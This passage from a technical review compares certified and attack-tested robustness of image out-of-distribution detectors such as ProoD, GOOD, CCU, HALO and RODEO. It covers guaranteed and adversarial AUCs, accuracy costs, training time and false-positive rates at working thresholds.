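Meinke and colleagues also retrained ACET and ATOM with the original code, but with their own architecture, a radius of 0.01 and OpenImages as training outliers, and the pattern almost reversed. For CIFAR-10, ACET's adversarial AUC was between 3.7% and 4.6% on the three photograph collections and 40.2% on smooth noise, while ATOM's was between 20.1% and 24.1% on the photographs and 73.2% on the noise. For CIFAR-100, ACET's was at most 12.8%, while ATOM's ranged from 50.3% to 80.7%. However, this ATOM model classified only 68.3% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 77.4%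 for an ordinary network.

Meinke and colleagues observed that both kinds of training give inconsistent results and sometimes produce almost no robustness. An adversarial AUC measured on one trained model is therefore only weak evidence about the training method.

Robustness to attacks on one set of outliers is also weak evidence of robustness on others. The retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an adversarial AUC of 98.4% on resized LSUN photographs but 12.1% on cropped ones. On held-out images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, its adversarial AUC was only 22.3%.

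For CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC exceeds the adversarial AUCs of both retrained models on all three photograph collections. Meinke and colleagues say that retraining does not explain this, because the published models do even worse. Their results contradict this for ACET, whose published CIFAR-10 model did far better than both the retrained one and ProoD's guarantees.

### What a gap between attack and certificate means

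On the main test sets, ProoD's AUC under attack is at most 1.4 points above its guaranteed AUC, so no other attack could have lowered it by more than another 1.4 points. The attack is therefore nearly optimal against ProoD, but not necessarily against ATOM or ACET. Their training makes them flat around outliers, so a search may stall there even if it works well on ProoD.

Wider gaps leave more open. In the table, both GOOD models are the CIFAR-10 versions retrained with OpenImages.

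| Model | Outliers | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀ | House numbers | 43.4% | 76.8% |
| GOOD₈₀ | Classrooms | 70.6% | 93.6% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | Classrooms | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 12.1% | 87.0% |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | Uniform noise | 79.7% | 95.2% |

On the classrooms, GOOD₁₀₀ has a higher guaranteed AUC, but GOOD₈₀ has a higher AUC under attack. GOOD₈₀'s worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 70.6% and 93.6%, so either model might be more robust. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD is harder to attack than ProoD because the attack has to raise confidence in an essentially random class.

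The results for plain Outlier Exposure suggest that ProoD's wide gaps on uniform noise come from its classifier. Under the same attacks, Outlier Exposure's AUC on this noise was 98.2% for CIFAR-10, 91.4% for CIFAR-100 and 84.6% for Restricted ImageNet, so a classifier without a certified detector resists these attacks about as well as ProoD. It is still unknown whether that classifier is robust near noise or just hard to attack.

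### Guarantees at three times the training radius

IBP bounds widen roughly in proportion to the radius, so a network with tight bounds at 0.01 usually has useful bounds at somewhat larger radii. Meinke and colleagues recalculated the guarantees at 8/255 without retraining. The table adds to the two ProoD results given earlier.

| Model | Outliers | Guaranteed AUC at 0.01 | Guaranteed AUC at 8/255 | Adversarial AUC at 8/255 |
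|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 53.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 19.7% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 57.5% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 52.7% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 43.4% | 38.6% | 74.3% |

The gap between attack and guarantee grew to at most 4.7 points for ProoD on the main test sets, so the bounds are still fairly tight at this radius.

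For CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUC of the retrained ATOM and ACET models fell below 10% on all four main outlier sets. For CIFAR-100, ATOM's good results dropped to between 10.4% and 23.5% under attack, which is still above ProoD's guarantee on smooth noise and classrooms but slightly below it on house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

### RODEO and HALO: attacks on both kinds of image

The adversarial AUC used so far measures only attacks on outliers. An attacker can also lower the classifier's confidence on in-distribution images so that the system rejects them. Attacks on both groups are harder to withstand because they move the groups' scores towards each other.

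*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) trains against both kinds of attack and generates its own training outliers. It uses a diffusion model to turn in-distribution images into pictures of related objects or defects, such as a nail or a broken screw when the class is "screw". The paper supports this approach with a simple model in which in-distribution data and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, and the best detector puts its threshold halfway between the centres of the in-distribution data and the training outliers.

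Suppose the in-distribution data are centred at 0, the test outliers at 4, both with width 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. With training outliers also centred at 4, the threshold is 2 and the attacker succeeds on 6.7% of the inputs of each kind. With training outliers centred at 6, the threshold moves to 3, and the attacker succeeds on only 0.6% of in-distribution inputs but 30.9% of outliers.

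Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO, which offers no proof of robustness, by attacking all test images with changes of up to 8/255. They used PGD with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, as well as two stronger collections of attacks. The lowest AUC was 68.8% for CIFAR-10 and 63.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 93.2% and 88.1% without an attack. According to the paper's text, these figures are averages over several outlier datasets, although the table's caption names only the other CIFAR dataset.

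The benefit of generated outliers depends on the task. When a single class counted as in-distribution, replacing the generated outliers with ImageNet photographs reduced the AUC under attack from 94.6% to 42.8% for MNIST digits, but only from 70.2% to 69.3% for CIFAR-10.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports results separately for each direction of attack. Its training method keeps the class probabilities similar when an attacker alters a labelled image or a training outlier, and pushes the probabilities on outliers towards uniform. In a two-dimensional example, training against attacks on only one kind of input left the detector open to attacks on the other. The table shows HALO's AUCs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

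| Outliers | No attack | Outliers attacked | In-distribution attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.6% | 82.3% | 80.9% | 61.9% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 70.6% |

With traffic signs as in-distribution and textures as outliers, the AUC was still 94.3% when both were attacked. For CIFAR-100, the AUC was between 24.1% and 33.6%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector rejecting everything would score 50%.

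HALO has no certificate either, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked whether their attack was too weak. Increasing PGD from 5 to 120 steps lowered the average AUC under attacks on outliers from 80.2% to 79.6%. Square Attack and images altered to fool a different detector both did less damage than PGD. These results are evidence that the gradients are informative. They are weaker evidence about flat regions, because more steps do not help a search that starts in the wrong place, and the published algorithm starts each attack from a single random point.

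Their results for ATOM show how much such evaluations can differ. When only the outliers were attacked, at 8/255, their CIFAR-10 version had AUCs between 49.8% and 89.2%, while their CIFAR-100 version had AUCs of practically zero. The versions that Meinke and colleagues retrained did better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Both the training and the attacks differed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

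### PRO: searching for low confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use gradient steps inside the detector. They observed that small changes can lower the confidence of outliers more than that of in-distribution images. Their method, PRO, therefore replaces a score $g(x)$ with the lowest score it can find nearby:

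$$g^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x + \delta)$$

An exact minimum would give a guarantee for any network. If an attacker changes an outlier $x$ into $x'$ without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$, then $x$ is in the ball around $x'$, so $g^*(x') \le g(x)$ and the attack could not raise the new score above the outlier's original score. But the scores of in-distribution images would also fall, so the AUC could still be poor. In practice, PRO takes a limited number of gradient steps and can miss the minimum, so it may not provide this guarantee.

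Chen and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case training loss on in-distribution images is below $E$, the average of the images' lowest confidences is above $e^{-E}$, or 61% for $E = 0.5$. The proof assumes this limit on the loss, which training against attacks does not establish, and it does not cover outliers.

The main tests of PRO use unaltered images, so they measure ordinary detection. With CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10, PRO raised the AUC of the entropy-based score GEN from 87.2% to 89.5% on an ordinary network and from 88.8% to 91.9% on one chosen for its robustness to image corruption. Stoica and colleagues describe PRO as resistant to attacks in one direction and vulnerable in the other. This fits the formula, because when an attacker lowers the score of an in-distribution image, PRO's search lowers it further.

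### Attacks aimed at the detector in 2026

Two evaluations from 2026 tested attacks on a classifier that also take the detector into account. Both used altered images that had a correct label, so they are only indirect evidence about outliers.

*TriScore* (2026) presents a detector for networks that are already trained and measures how many inputs an attacker can get misclassified without detection. On the Swin-T network, an attack aimed only at the classifier succeeded for 16.3% of inputs. Adding the detector to the attack's objective raised this to 99.3%. Across all four networks, the most effective weighting of the two aims gave success rates of 86.5% to 99.3%, but putting too much weight on evading the detector reduced them to 14.8% to 24.2%. Testing only that weight would have greatly overestimated robustness. The paper concludes that TriScore is not robust to attacks that also target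 the detector.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the attacker alters CIFAR-10 images heavily while keeping the classifier's loss low. At first, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the network's internal features are, caught all these images. After the attacker added a tiny penalty for this distance, the detector caught none, and the attack on the classifier still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

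### High measured robustness or a lower guarantee

HALO is a good argument for doing without a certificate. The table compares HALO with ProoD when an attacker changes only the outliers, by up to 8/255 per pixel.

| In-distribution and outliers | HALO: adversarial AUC | ProoD: adversarial AUC | ProoD: guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 82.3% | 50.8% | 46.9% |
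| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 43.0% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 54.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

HALO has an advantage because it was trained at this radius, while ProoD was trained at 0.01. But ProoD's adversarial AUC is an upper limit on its worst-case AUC, so a better proof could not bring ProoD's guarantee up to HALO's measured values. If those values are close to HALO's true worst-case AUC, HALO is much more robust in all four cases.

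The main reason for doubt is the retest of ATOM and ACET, in which three of the four published models had almost no robustness on most outlier sets, even at a smaller radius than the one at which their developers had reported nearly perfect results. A new attack would have to lower HALO's AUC by more than 26 points to reverse the order in the table's first row. ATOM's results fell by more than that, but ACET's CIFAR-10 model kept an AUC of at least 80.5% under the same attacks.

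HALO is therefore probably better than ProoD against random damage or casual tampering. Against someone with more time and better attacks than the evaluators had, only ProoD's guarantee is certain to hold, and it is below 50% in every row.

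## What certification costs in accuracy, detection and computing

ProoD's guarantees are low, but a low guarantee can be worth having if its drawbacks are small. A certified classifier may label fewer ordinary images correctly, recognise fewer unaltered outliers, or need more training time or memory than a network without a certificate. Studies use different architectures, training outliers and training schedules, which can affect the results more than certification does. The fairest baseline is therefore usually an uncertified network from the same study.

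### CCU beside Outlier Exposure

Meinke and Hein conclude that CCU does not worsen test accuracy or outlier detection. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network misclassifies.

| Collection | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
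| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% |

On the first four collections, CCU's error rate is within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary network's. For CIFAR-10, this is 20 of 10,000 photographs, and two equally good networks could easily differ by that much. On CIFAR-100, CCU's error rate is 2.6 points higher. Outlier Exposure, which provides no certificate, raises it by 1.4 points, so about half of CCU's increase may come from training on outliers.

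The mixture formula does not change the order of the classes, so the Gaussian densities can affect accuracy only by influencing the classifier's training. They do not always lower it. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CCU on CIFAR-10 with their own shallower architecture, it reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network and 90.7% for Outlier Exposure. Differences of about a percentage point in either direction probably reflect details of training more than the certificate.

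CCU's ordinary detection is also close to that of Outlier Exposure. These are some of the AUCs that Meinke and Hein measured on unaltered outliers:

| In-distribution | Outliers | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 87.5% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| | House numbers (SVHN) | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
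| | House numbers (SVHN) | 78.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| | Smoothed noise | 73.4% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2% | 95.8% | 92.0% |

CCU loses about a point on photographs similar to the in-distribution data and almost four points on letters, though it still does better than the ordinary network. It gains most on noise, where its densities are also most informative.

### Two baselines for GOOD

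Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD provides certificates with almost no loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ labels 90.1% of test photographs correctly, the same share as an ordinary network with the same architecture. GOOD₁₀₀ is more accurate than the ordinary network on house numbers (96.3% against 95.5%) but less accurate on MNIST (98.7% against 99.4%), where it makes more than twice as many errors.

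For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, however, the ordinary networks trained for 420 passes through the labelled images, while GOOD started from a pretrained network and trained for another 900. GOOD₀ is a better baseline because it differs from the other versions only in having no boxes around the outliers. Its accuracy is 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.0% on house numbers. Compared with GOOD₀, certification lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on house numbers and still causes no measurable loss on CIFAR-10.

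A year later, in their paper on ProoD, Meinke and the same two colleagues judged GOOD's accuracy much more harshly, calling it far from the state of the art. Their ordinary 18-layer network reaches 95.01% on CIFAR-10, so GOOD₈₀ makes about twice as many errors. When they retrained GOOD with OpenImages as training outliers, accuracy fell further, to 87.4% for GOOD₈₀ and 87.0% for GOOD₁₀₀.

The new training outliers explain only part of this fall. Outlier Exposure on the deeper network fell 0.6 points after the same change, from 95.5% to 94.9%, whereas GOOD₈₀ fell 2.7 points. GOOD seems to depend more on suitable training outliers, although the difference in architecture may also contribute.

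The two papers disagree mainly about the baseline. Comparing GOOD with an equally shallow network isolates the effect of the certified loss, which is close to zero for CIFAR-10 accuracy with the original training outliers. Comparing it with a deeper network also includes the accuracy lost by using a shallow architecture, which GOOD needs to keep its interval bounds tight. Someone choosing a classifier for practical use could pick the deeper network, so for them GOOD lowers accuracy by about five points, or almost eight with OpenImages.

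On CIFAR-100, GOOD's accuracy stayed below 25%, while an ordinary 18-layer network reached 77.4%. This shows that GOOD does not transfer easily to a task with more classes. The experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a well-tuned version would lose, because Meinke and colleagues kept the settings from CIFAR-10 and did not report an ordinary network with GOOD's architecture.

### The price of GOOD's certificates in detection

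GOOD's main drawback on CIFAR-10 is weaker ordinary detection, which accuracy doesn't measure. GOOD can apply the certified loss to only the easier training outliers, and increasing the share it covers strengthens the guarantee but worsens ordinary detection. The AUCs in the table are for CIFAR-100 outliers, with a radius of 0.01 for the guarantee.

| Training outliers with the certified loss | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
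|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 24.8% |
| 60% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the ordinary AUC falls by 23 points. The trade-off is favourable at first. Certifying the easiest 60% raises the guaranteed AUC by 34.9 points and lowers the ordinary AUC by 4.3. Going from 95% to 100% raises the guaranteed AUC by only 3.4 points and lowers the ordinary AUC by 10.3.

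On the same images, Outlier Exposure has an AUC of 92.4%, and the ordinary network, which was trained without outliers, has 84.3%. GOOD₈₀ therefore loses nearly all the benefit of training on outliers, and GOOD₁₀₀ detects unaltered outliers much worse than the ordinary network. The loss in AUC is larger with OpenImages, where GOOD₈₀ has an AUC of 76.7% on CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 91.1% for Outlier Exposure and 90.0% for the ordinary network, although the deeper architecture of these two gives them an advantage.

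Results on the other two tasks, whose training outliers rarely look like digits, show that this loss is not inevitable. For house numbers, the AUC on photographs is at least 99.0% at every quantile. For MNIST, training with boxes improves ordinary detection of handwritten letters from 92.9% for GOOD₀ to 99.0% for GOOD₁₀₀, compared with 92.7% for Outlier Exposure.

### ProoD: the same accuracy, a weaker guarantee

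ProoD comes much closer to providing certificates for free. Its classifier has the same architecture as the two baselines in this table of accuracies:

| In-distribution | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01% | 94.91% | 94.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38% | 77.25% | 77.16% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34% | 97.10% | 97.25% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the accuracies of ProoD and Outlier Exposure differ by eight and nine photographs out of 10,000. Meinke and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-10 experiment five times with Tiny Images as training outliers, and mean accuracy was 95.60% for ProoD and 95.56% for Outlier Exposure. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain because another table in their paper lists 76.51% for what should be the same ProoD model, though that would still be a loss of only 0.7 points.

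Methods without certificates can lose more accuracy than certified ones. The retrained versions of ACET and ATOM, which train against attacks on outliers, had accuracies of 93.4% and 93.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ACET's accuracy was 73.0%, over four points below ProoD's, and ATOM's was even lower.

ProoD also loses little in ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues compared its AUC with that of Outlier Exposure on four kinds of outlier for each of the three collections. ProoD was worse in four of these twelve cases, equal in five and better in three. Its largest loss was 1.3 points, from 91.1% to 89.8%, for the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 outliers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it lost 0.8 points each on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, and 0.6 on smooth noise. Its largest gain was one point, for the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers.

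Certification can reduce performance more with a different bias shift, the constant that raises the detector's score after training. The CIFAR-100 version trained with Tiny Images has a smaller shift and a stronger guarantee, but its ordinary AUC on CIFAR-10 photographs was 80.5%, 3.4 points below the 83.9% for Outlier Exposure with the same training outliers. Its accuracy was also half a point lower.

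ProoD keeps its accuracy because only its detector needs tight interval bounds. It therefore avoids most of GOOD's losses in accuracy and ordinary detection. However, its certificate depends on this weak detector alone, and the bias shift loosens the certificate further, so the guarantee is weaker than the detector could provide.

### Training time and memory

Meinke and colleagues report the following training times for ProoD:

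| Network | Passes through the labelled images | Graphics cards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, CIFAR | 1,000 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 16 hours |
| Classifier, CIFAR | 100 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Detector, Restricted ImageNet | 50 | One RTX 2080 Ti | 44 hours |
| Classifier, Restricted ImageNet | 75 | Four V100s | 15 hours |

The Outlier Exposure baseline uses the same classifier and training settings as ProoD, so it should take about as long to train as ProoD's classifier alone. On CIFAR, also training the detector makes ProoD's training nearly five times as long. Searching for a good bias shift adds more time because it requires training a separate classifier for each of seven values. With the search included, ProoD takes about 46 hours on one GPU, almost eleven times as long as Outlier Exposure.

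Developers can avoid most of this extra computing. Training a CIFAR detector would take less than two hours with the 100 passes that Meinke and colleagues consider sufficient. A developer who attaches the detector to a finished Outlier Exposure classifier can also compare several shifts without further training.

GOOD needs a long training schedule because it must introduce the certified loss slowly, but each step takes fairly little computation. A step uses 128 labelled images and 128 outliers. If bounding an outlier takes as much computation as running the network twice, the step takes about one and a half times as much as an Outlier Exposure step. ACET runs a 40-step attack on every training outlier, and each attack step needs a gradient. Meinke and colleagues considered ACET and ATOM too computationally demanding to train at ImageNet's resolution, whereas ProoD's detector took less than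 two days.

ProoD also has an advantage in model size. Its CIFAR detector needs less than a third of the memory of the classifier it accompanies and less than a tenth of that of GOOD's network. GOOD's network is large even though it is shallow, because about 95% of its weights are in a single layer that connects 65,536 values to 512 units.

CCU trains for 100 passes over the training data, as does the ordinary network in its study. For CIFAR images, the 200 centres of its mixtures contain about 600,000 numbers, and the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for its distance contains about 9.4 million. This is a modest addition, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of pixel values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the full matrix would have 22.7 billion entries and need about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each.

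### Certified labels have become cheaper since 2020

In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared GOOD with networks that are guaranteed to keep the same label when an in-distribution image changes slightly. They reported 71.2% accuracy for one such network, trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 2/255 (about 0.008), and 90.1% for GOOD at the slightly larger radius of 0.01. On house numbers, accuracy was 85.2% for the network with guaranteed labels and 96.3% for GOOD, even though GOOD's radius was three times as large.

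Newer methods have more than halved the gap on CIFAR-10. The table shows results at 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the label is correct throughout the ball.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CC-Dist (February 2026) | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| AD-CERT (June 2026) | 79.2% | 65.1% |

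*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, whose figures are averages over six training runs. The AD-CERT and IBP figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). GOOD is now 8.5 points more accurate than the most accurate label-certified network in the table, and ProoD is about 13 points more accurate than that network. Much of ProoD's lead comes from its deeper classifier.

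Both new methods relax the pressure for tight interval bounds. AD-CERT, for example, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first term compares the network's class probabilities on an attacked image with those of a teacher, a network already trained to resist attacks. The second term is the loss computed from interval bounds over the whole ball. CC-Dist also learns from such a teacher, but mainly by copying the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. When Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, lowering $\alpha$ improved ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first as $\alpha$ fell, then dropped steeply once the interval bounds had too little influence.

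Such networks need a slower verifier, which splits the problem into smaller cases when simple bounds fail. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image. If all 10,000 test images took that long, one machine would need 69 days. GOOD and ProoD calculate a certificate in about the time it takes to run the certified network twice. A similar mixture of losses might help ProoD's detector recognise more outliers, but certifying the detector could then require a slower verifier too.

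In these studies, certified networks are still much less accurate than the teachers they learn from. De Palma's teacher labels 88.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the certified network labels 81.6% correctly. For Melis and colleagues, the figures are 88.7% and 79.2%. The teachers are hard to attack but almost impossible to certify, and De Palma's verifier succeeded on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the certified network's accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 40.3% for its teacher.

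Increasing the radius lowers accuracy when labels are certified, but not with ProoD. When the radius of permitted change grows from 2/255 to 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs falls from 79.2% to 53.7%, and its certified accuracy falls to 35.8%. An architecture with built-in limits on its sensitivity reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255, but its ordinary accuracy is only 54.8%. ProoD's classifier keeps its 95% accuracy whatever radius the detector's certificate covers, though a larger radius lowers the guaranteed AUC.

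### Flat where there is nothing to distinguish

Certifying low confidence can reduce accuracy less than certifying labels because it is a weaker requirement. Suppose certain photographs of cats and dogs differ only in a faint striped pattern that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.003. Changing each pixel by 0.006 reverses the pattern. A classifier whose labels are certified against changes of up to 2/255 (about 0.008) per pixel therefore cannot use the pattern and must misclassify some of these photographs. A classifier certified only for low confidence on buses can use it, provided that a stronger feature, such as overall shape, keeps its confidence low on every slightly altered image of a bus.

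The network has nothing to distinguish around an image of a bus, so its output can be constant there. Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that all units of a layer may be off around an outlier, whereas a network that classifies well is unlikely to be completely flat around an in-distribution image. Flatness also makes certification easy, because if IBP shows that every unit of a layer stays off throughout the box, that layer outputs exactly zero and the remaining layers add no error. Many units must be on around a photograph of a dog for the network to identify the dog, and their intervals usually widen from layer to layer.

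GOOD's training outliers for CIFAR-10 include pictures of dogs. Training the network to be less confident on these pictures also makes it less confident on labelled dogs. It still classifies a dog correctly if "dog" is the most probable class, whether at 40% or 90%, which explains how GOOD₁₀₀ can keep its accuracy while its ordinary AUC falls.

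## What the certified numbers mean at a working alarm threshold

The guaranteed AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, but a deployed system has to use a single threshold. Researchers commonly choose the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measure what share of outliers it accepts. This share is called the false-positive rate because each accepted outlier is mistaken for an in-distribution input. At a rate of 100%, no outlier sets off the alarm.

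For each outlier, the adversarial rate uses the highest confidence an attack found, and the guaranteed rate uses the certified bound, as in the corresponding AUCs. A lower rate is better, so the guaranteed rate is the higher of the two, and the true worst-case rate lies between them.

### Guaranteed rates at 95% acceptance

Meinke and colleagues report these rates in an appendix to the ProoD paper. Each table cell gives the false-positive rate for unaltered outliers, the adversarial rate and the guaranteed rate, all in per cent. The radius is 0.01, and GOOD₈₀ is the version retrained with OpenImages.

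| In-distribution and outliers | ProoD | GOOD₈₀ | ProoD's detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 48.0 / 99.7 / 99.9 | 65.1 / 84.8 / 100 | 83.9 / 87.2 / 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.1 / 100 / 100 | 26.8 / 48.8 / 100 | 76.9 / 84.2 / 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, classrooms | 0.0 / 98.7 / 100 | 6.0 / 24.7 / 100 | 76.7 / 84.7 / 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10, smooth noise | 0.0 / 100 / 100 | 19.6 / 52.8 / 100 | 96.6 / 98.4 / 98.4 |
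| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 18.5 / 100 / 100 | – | 59.2 / 65.0 / 65.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | 0.5 / 100 / 100 | – | 51.0 / 66.5 / 67.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet, cars | 0.0 / 100 / 100 | – | 51.7 / 62.3 / 63.7 |

ProoD's guaranteed rate is also 100% on all four outlier sets for CIFAR-100 and on smooth noise for Restricted ImageNet. So neither ProoD nor GOOD gives a useful worst-case guarantee at this threshold. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can give useful bounds on this rate.

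The two failures have different causes. For ProoD, the attacks succeeded on at least 98.7% of the outliers, so a tighter proof could hardly help. For GOOD₈₀, the attacks got only 24.7% of the classrooms past the alarm, so the true worst-case rate could be anywhere from 24.7% to 100%. GOOD₈₀ may be far more robust than ProoD at this threshold, but its certificates do not prove it.

Franco and colleagues obtained a better guaranteed false-positive rate for the original GOOD classifier, trained with Tiny Images. It averaged 72.5% over eight outlier sets, compared with 100% for ProoD. If GOOD's rate was 0 on the two noise sets, it averaged 96.6% on the other six, so its advantage may come mostly from the noise sets.

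When Franco and colleagues retrained ProoD, its guaranteed rate was 91.9%. The same comparison wrongly lists a guaranteed rate of 0% for ATOM, even though their attack got 51.6% of the outliers accepted.

The detector alone has somewhat better certified guarantees than the complete ProoD model. On Restricted ImageNet, its certificates guarantee that it rejects about a third of the test pictures of flowers, aircraft and cars, however an attacker alters them within the balls. But it accepts more than half of these pictures even when they are unaltered, whereas ProoD accepts at most 18.5%.

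An operator could run both alarms and reject an image when either goes off. Each rejects 5% of in-distribution images, so together they reject at most 10%. They would accept at most 18.5% of the test's flower images when unaltered and at most 65.2% under attack.

### How an AUC of 50% can coexist with a rate of 100%

Suppose ten in-distribution images have confidences of 99, 97, 95, 93, 91, 85, 75, 65, 55 and 35%. Ten outliers have certified bounds of 100, 98, 96, 94, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40%.

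No in-distribution image exceeds the bound of 100%, and one exceeds the bound of 98%. The counts for all ten bounds, in order, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. They add up to 50 of the 100 pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 50%.

To accept at least 95% of ten images, the operator must accept all ten, including the one at 35%. Every certified bound is above 35%, so the guaranteed false-positive rate is 100%. A stricter threshold improves the guarantee but rejects more genuine images:

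| In-distribution images accepted | Lowest accepted confidence | Guaranteed false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% | 80% |
| 7 of 10 | 75% | 60% |
| 5 of 10 | 91% | 40% |
| 1 of 10 | 99% | 10% |

The AUC gives equal weight to all in-distribution images, while the threshold depends on the least confident ones. In an extreme case, 6% of in-distribution images could have confidence below every bound and the other 94% above every bound. The guaranteed AUC would be 94%, but accepting 95% of the in-distribution images would require a threshold below all the bounds.

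If an operator sets the threshold to accept only the more confident half of in-distribution images, a guaranteed AUC above 50% ensures that some outliers are rejected. Let $r$ be the share of outliers whose bounds are below that threshold. An image from the less confident half can exceed at most a share $r$ of the bounds, while an image from the other half can exceed all of them. The guaranteed AUC is therefore at most $(r+1)/2$, so $r$ is at least twice the AUC minus 1. For ProoD's 67.4% on aircraft, at least 34.8% of the aircraft are certain to be rejected. The detector alone ensures almost as much, 32.2%, while accepting 95% of in-distribution images.

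### Guaranteed AUCs below 50%

For CIFAR-100 outliers, ProoD's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 is 46.1%. This means that in 46.1% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 photograph and one outlier, no change to the outlier within the ball can reverse the correct order. In the other 53.9%, the outlier's bound is at least as high as the photograph's confidence, so the certificate does not exclude a wrong order. With a guaranteed AUC of 0, every pair might be reversible, and attacks on plain Outlier Exposure reversed nearly all of them.

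A detector that ignores the picture and assigns a random score would have a worst-case AUC of 50%, because altering the picture would not affect the score. ProoD's guarantee of 46.1% is therefore valuable only in combination with its AUC of 89.8% on unaltered outliers, where the random detector would still have 50%.

### Certificates at run time

A program can calculate GOOD's or ProoD's bound for every arriving image, but this adds little to the alarm. The bound is never lower than the image's confidence, so when the bound is below the threshold, the confidence is too, and the alarm already goes off. Any image with confidence above the threshold also has a bound above it, whether it is an ordinary photo of a dog or a manipulated photo of a chimpanzee.

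A bound below the threshold can show that tampering did not cause an image to be rejected. Suppose someone changed each pixel by at most 0.01 before the image arrived. The unaltered image lies in the ball of radius 0.01 around the received one, so if the bound for that ball is below the threshold, the system would have rejected the unaltered image too. If the change was larger, the unaltered image may lie outside the ball, where the bound does not apply.

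Protecting accepted images would require a lower bound on confidence, but GOOD and ProoD certify only an upper bound. If the lowest confidence in the ball around a received image is above the threshold, the system would also have accepted the unaltered image.

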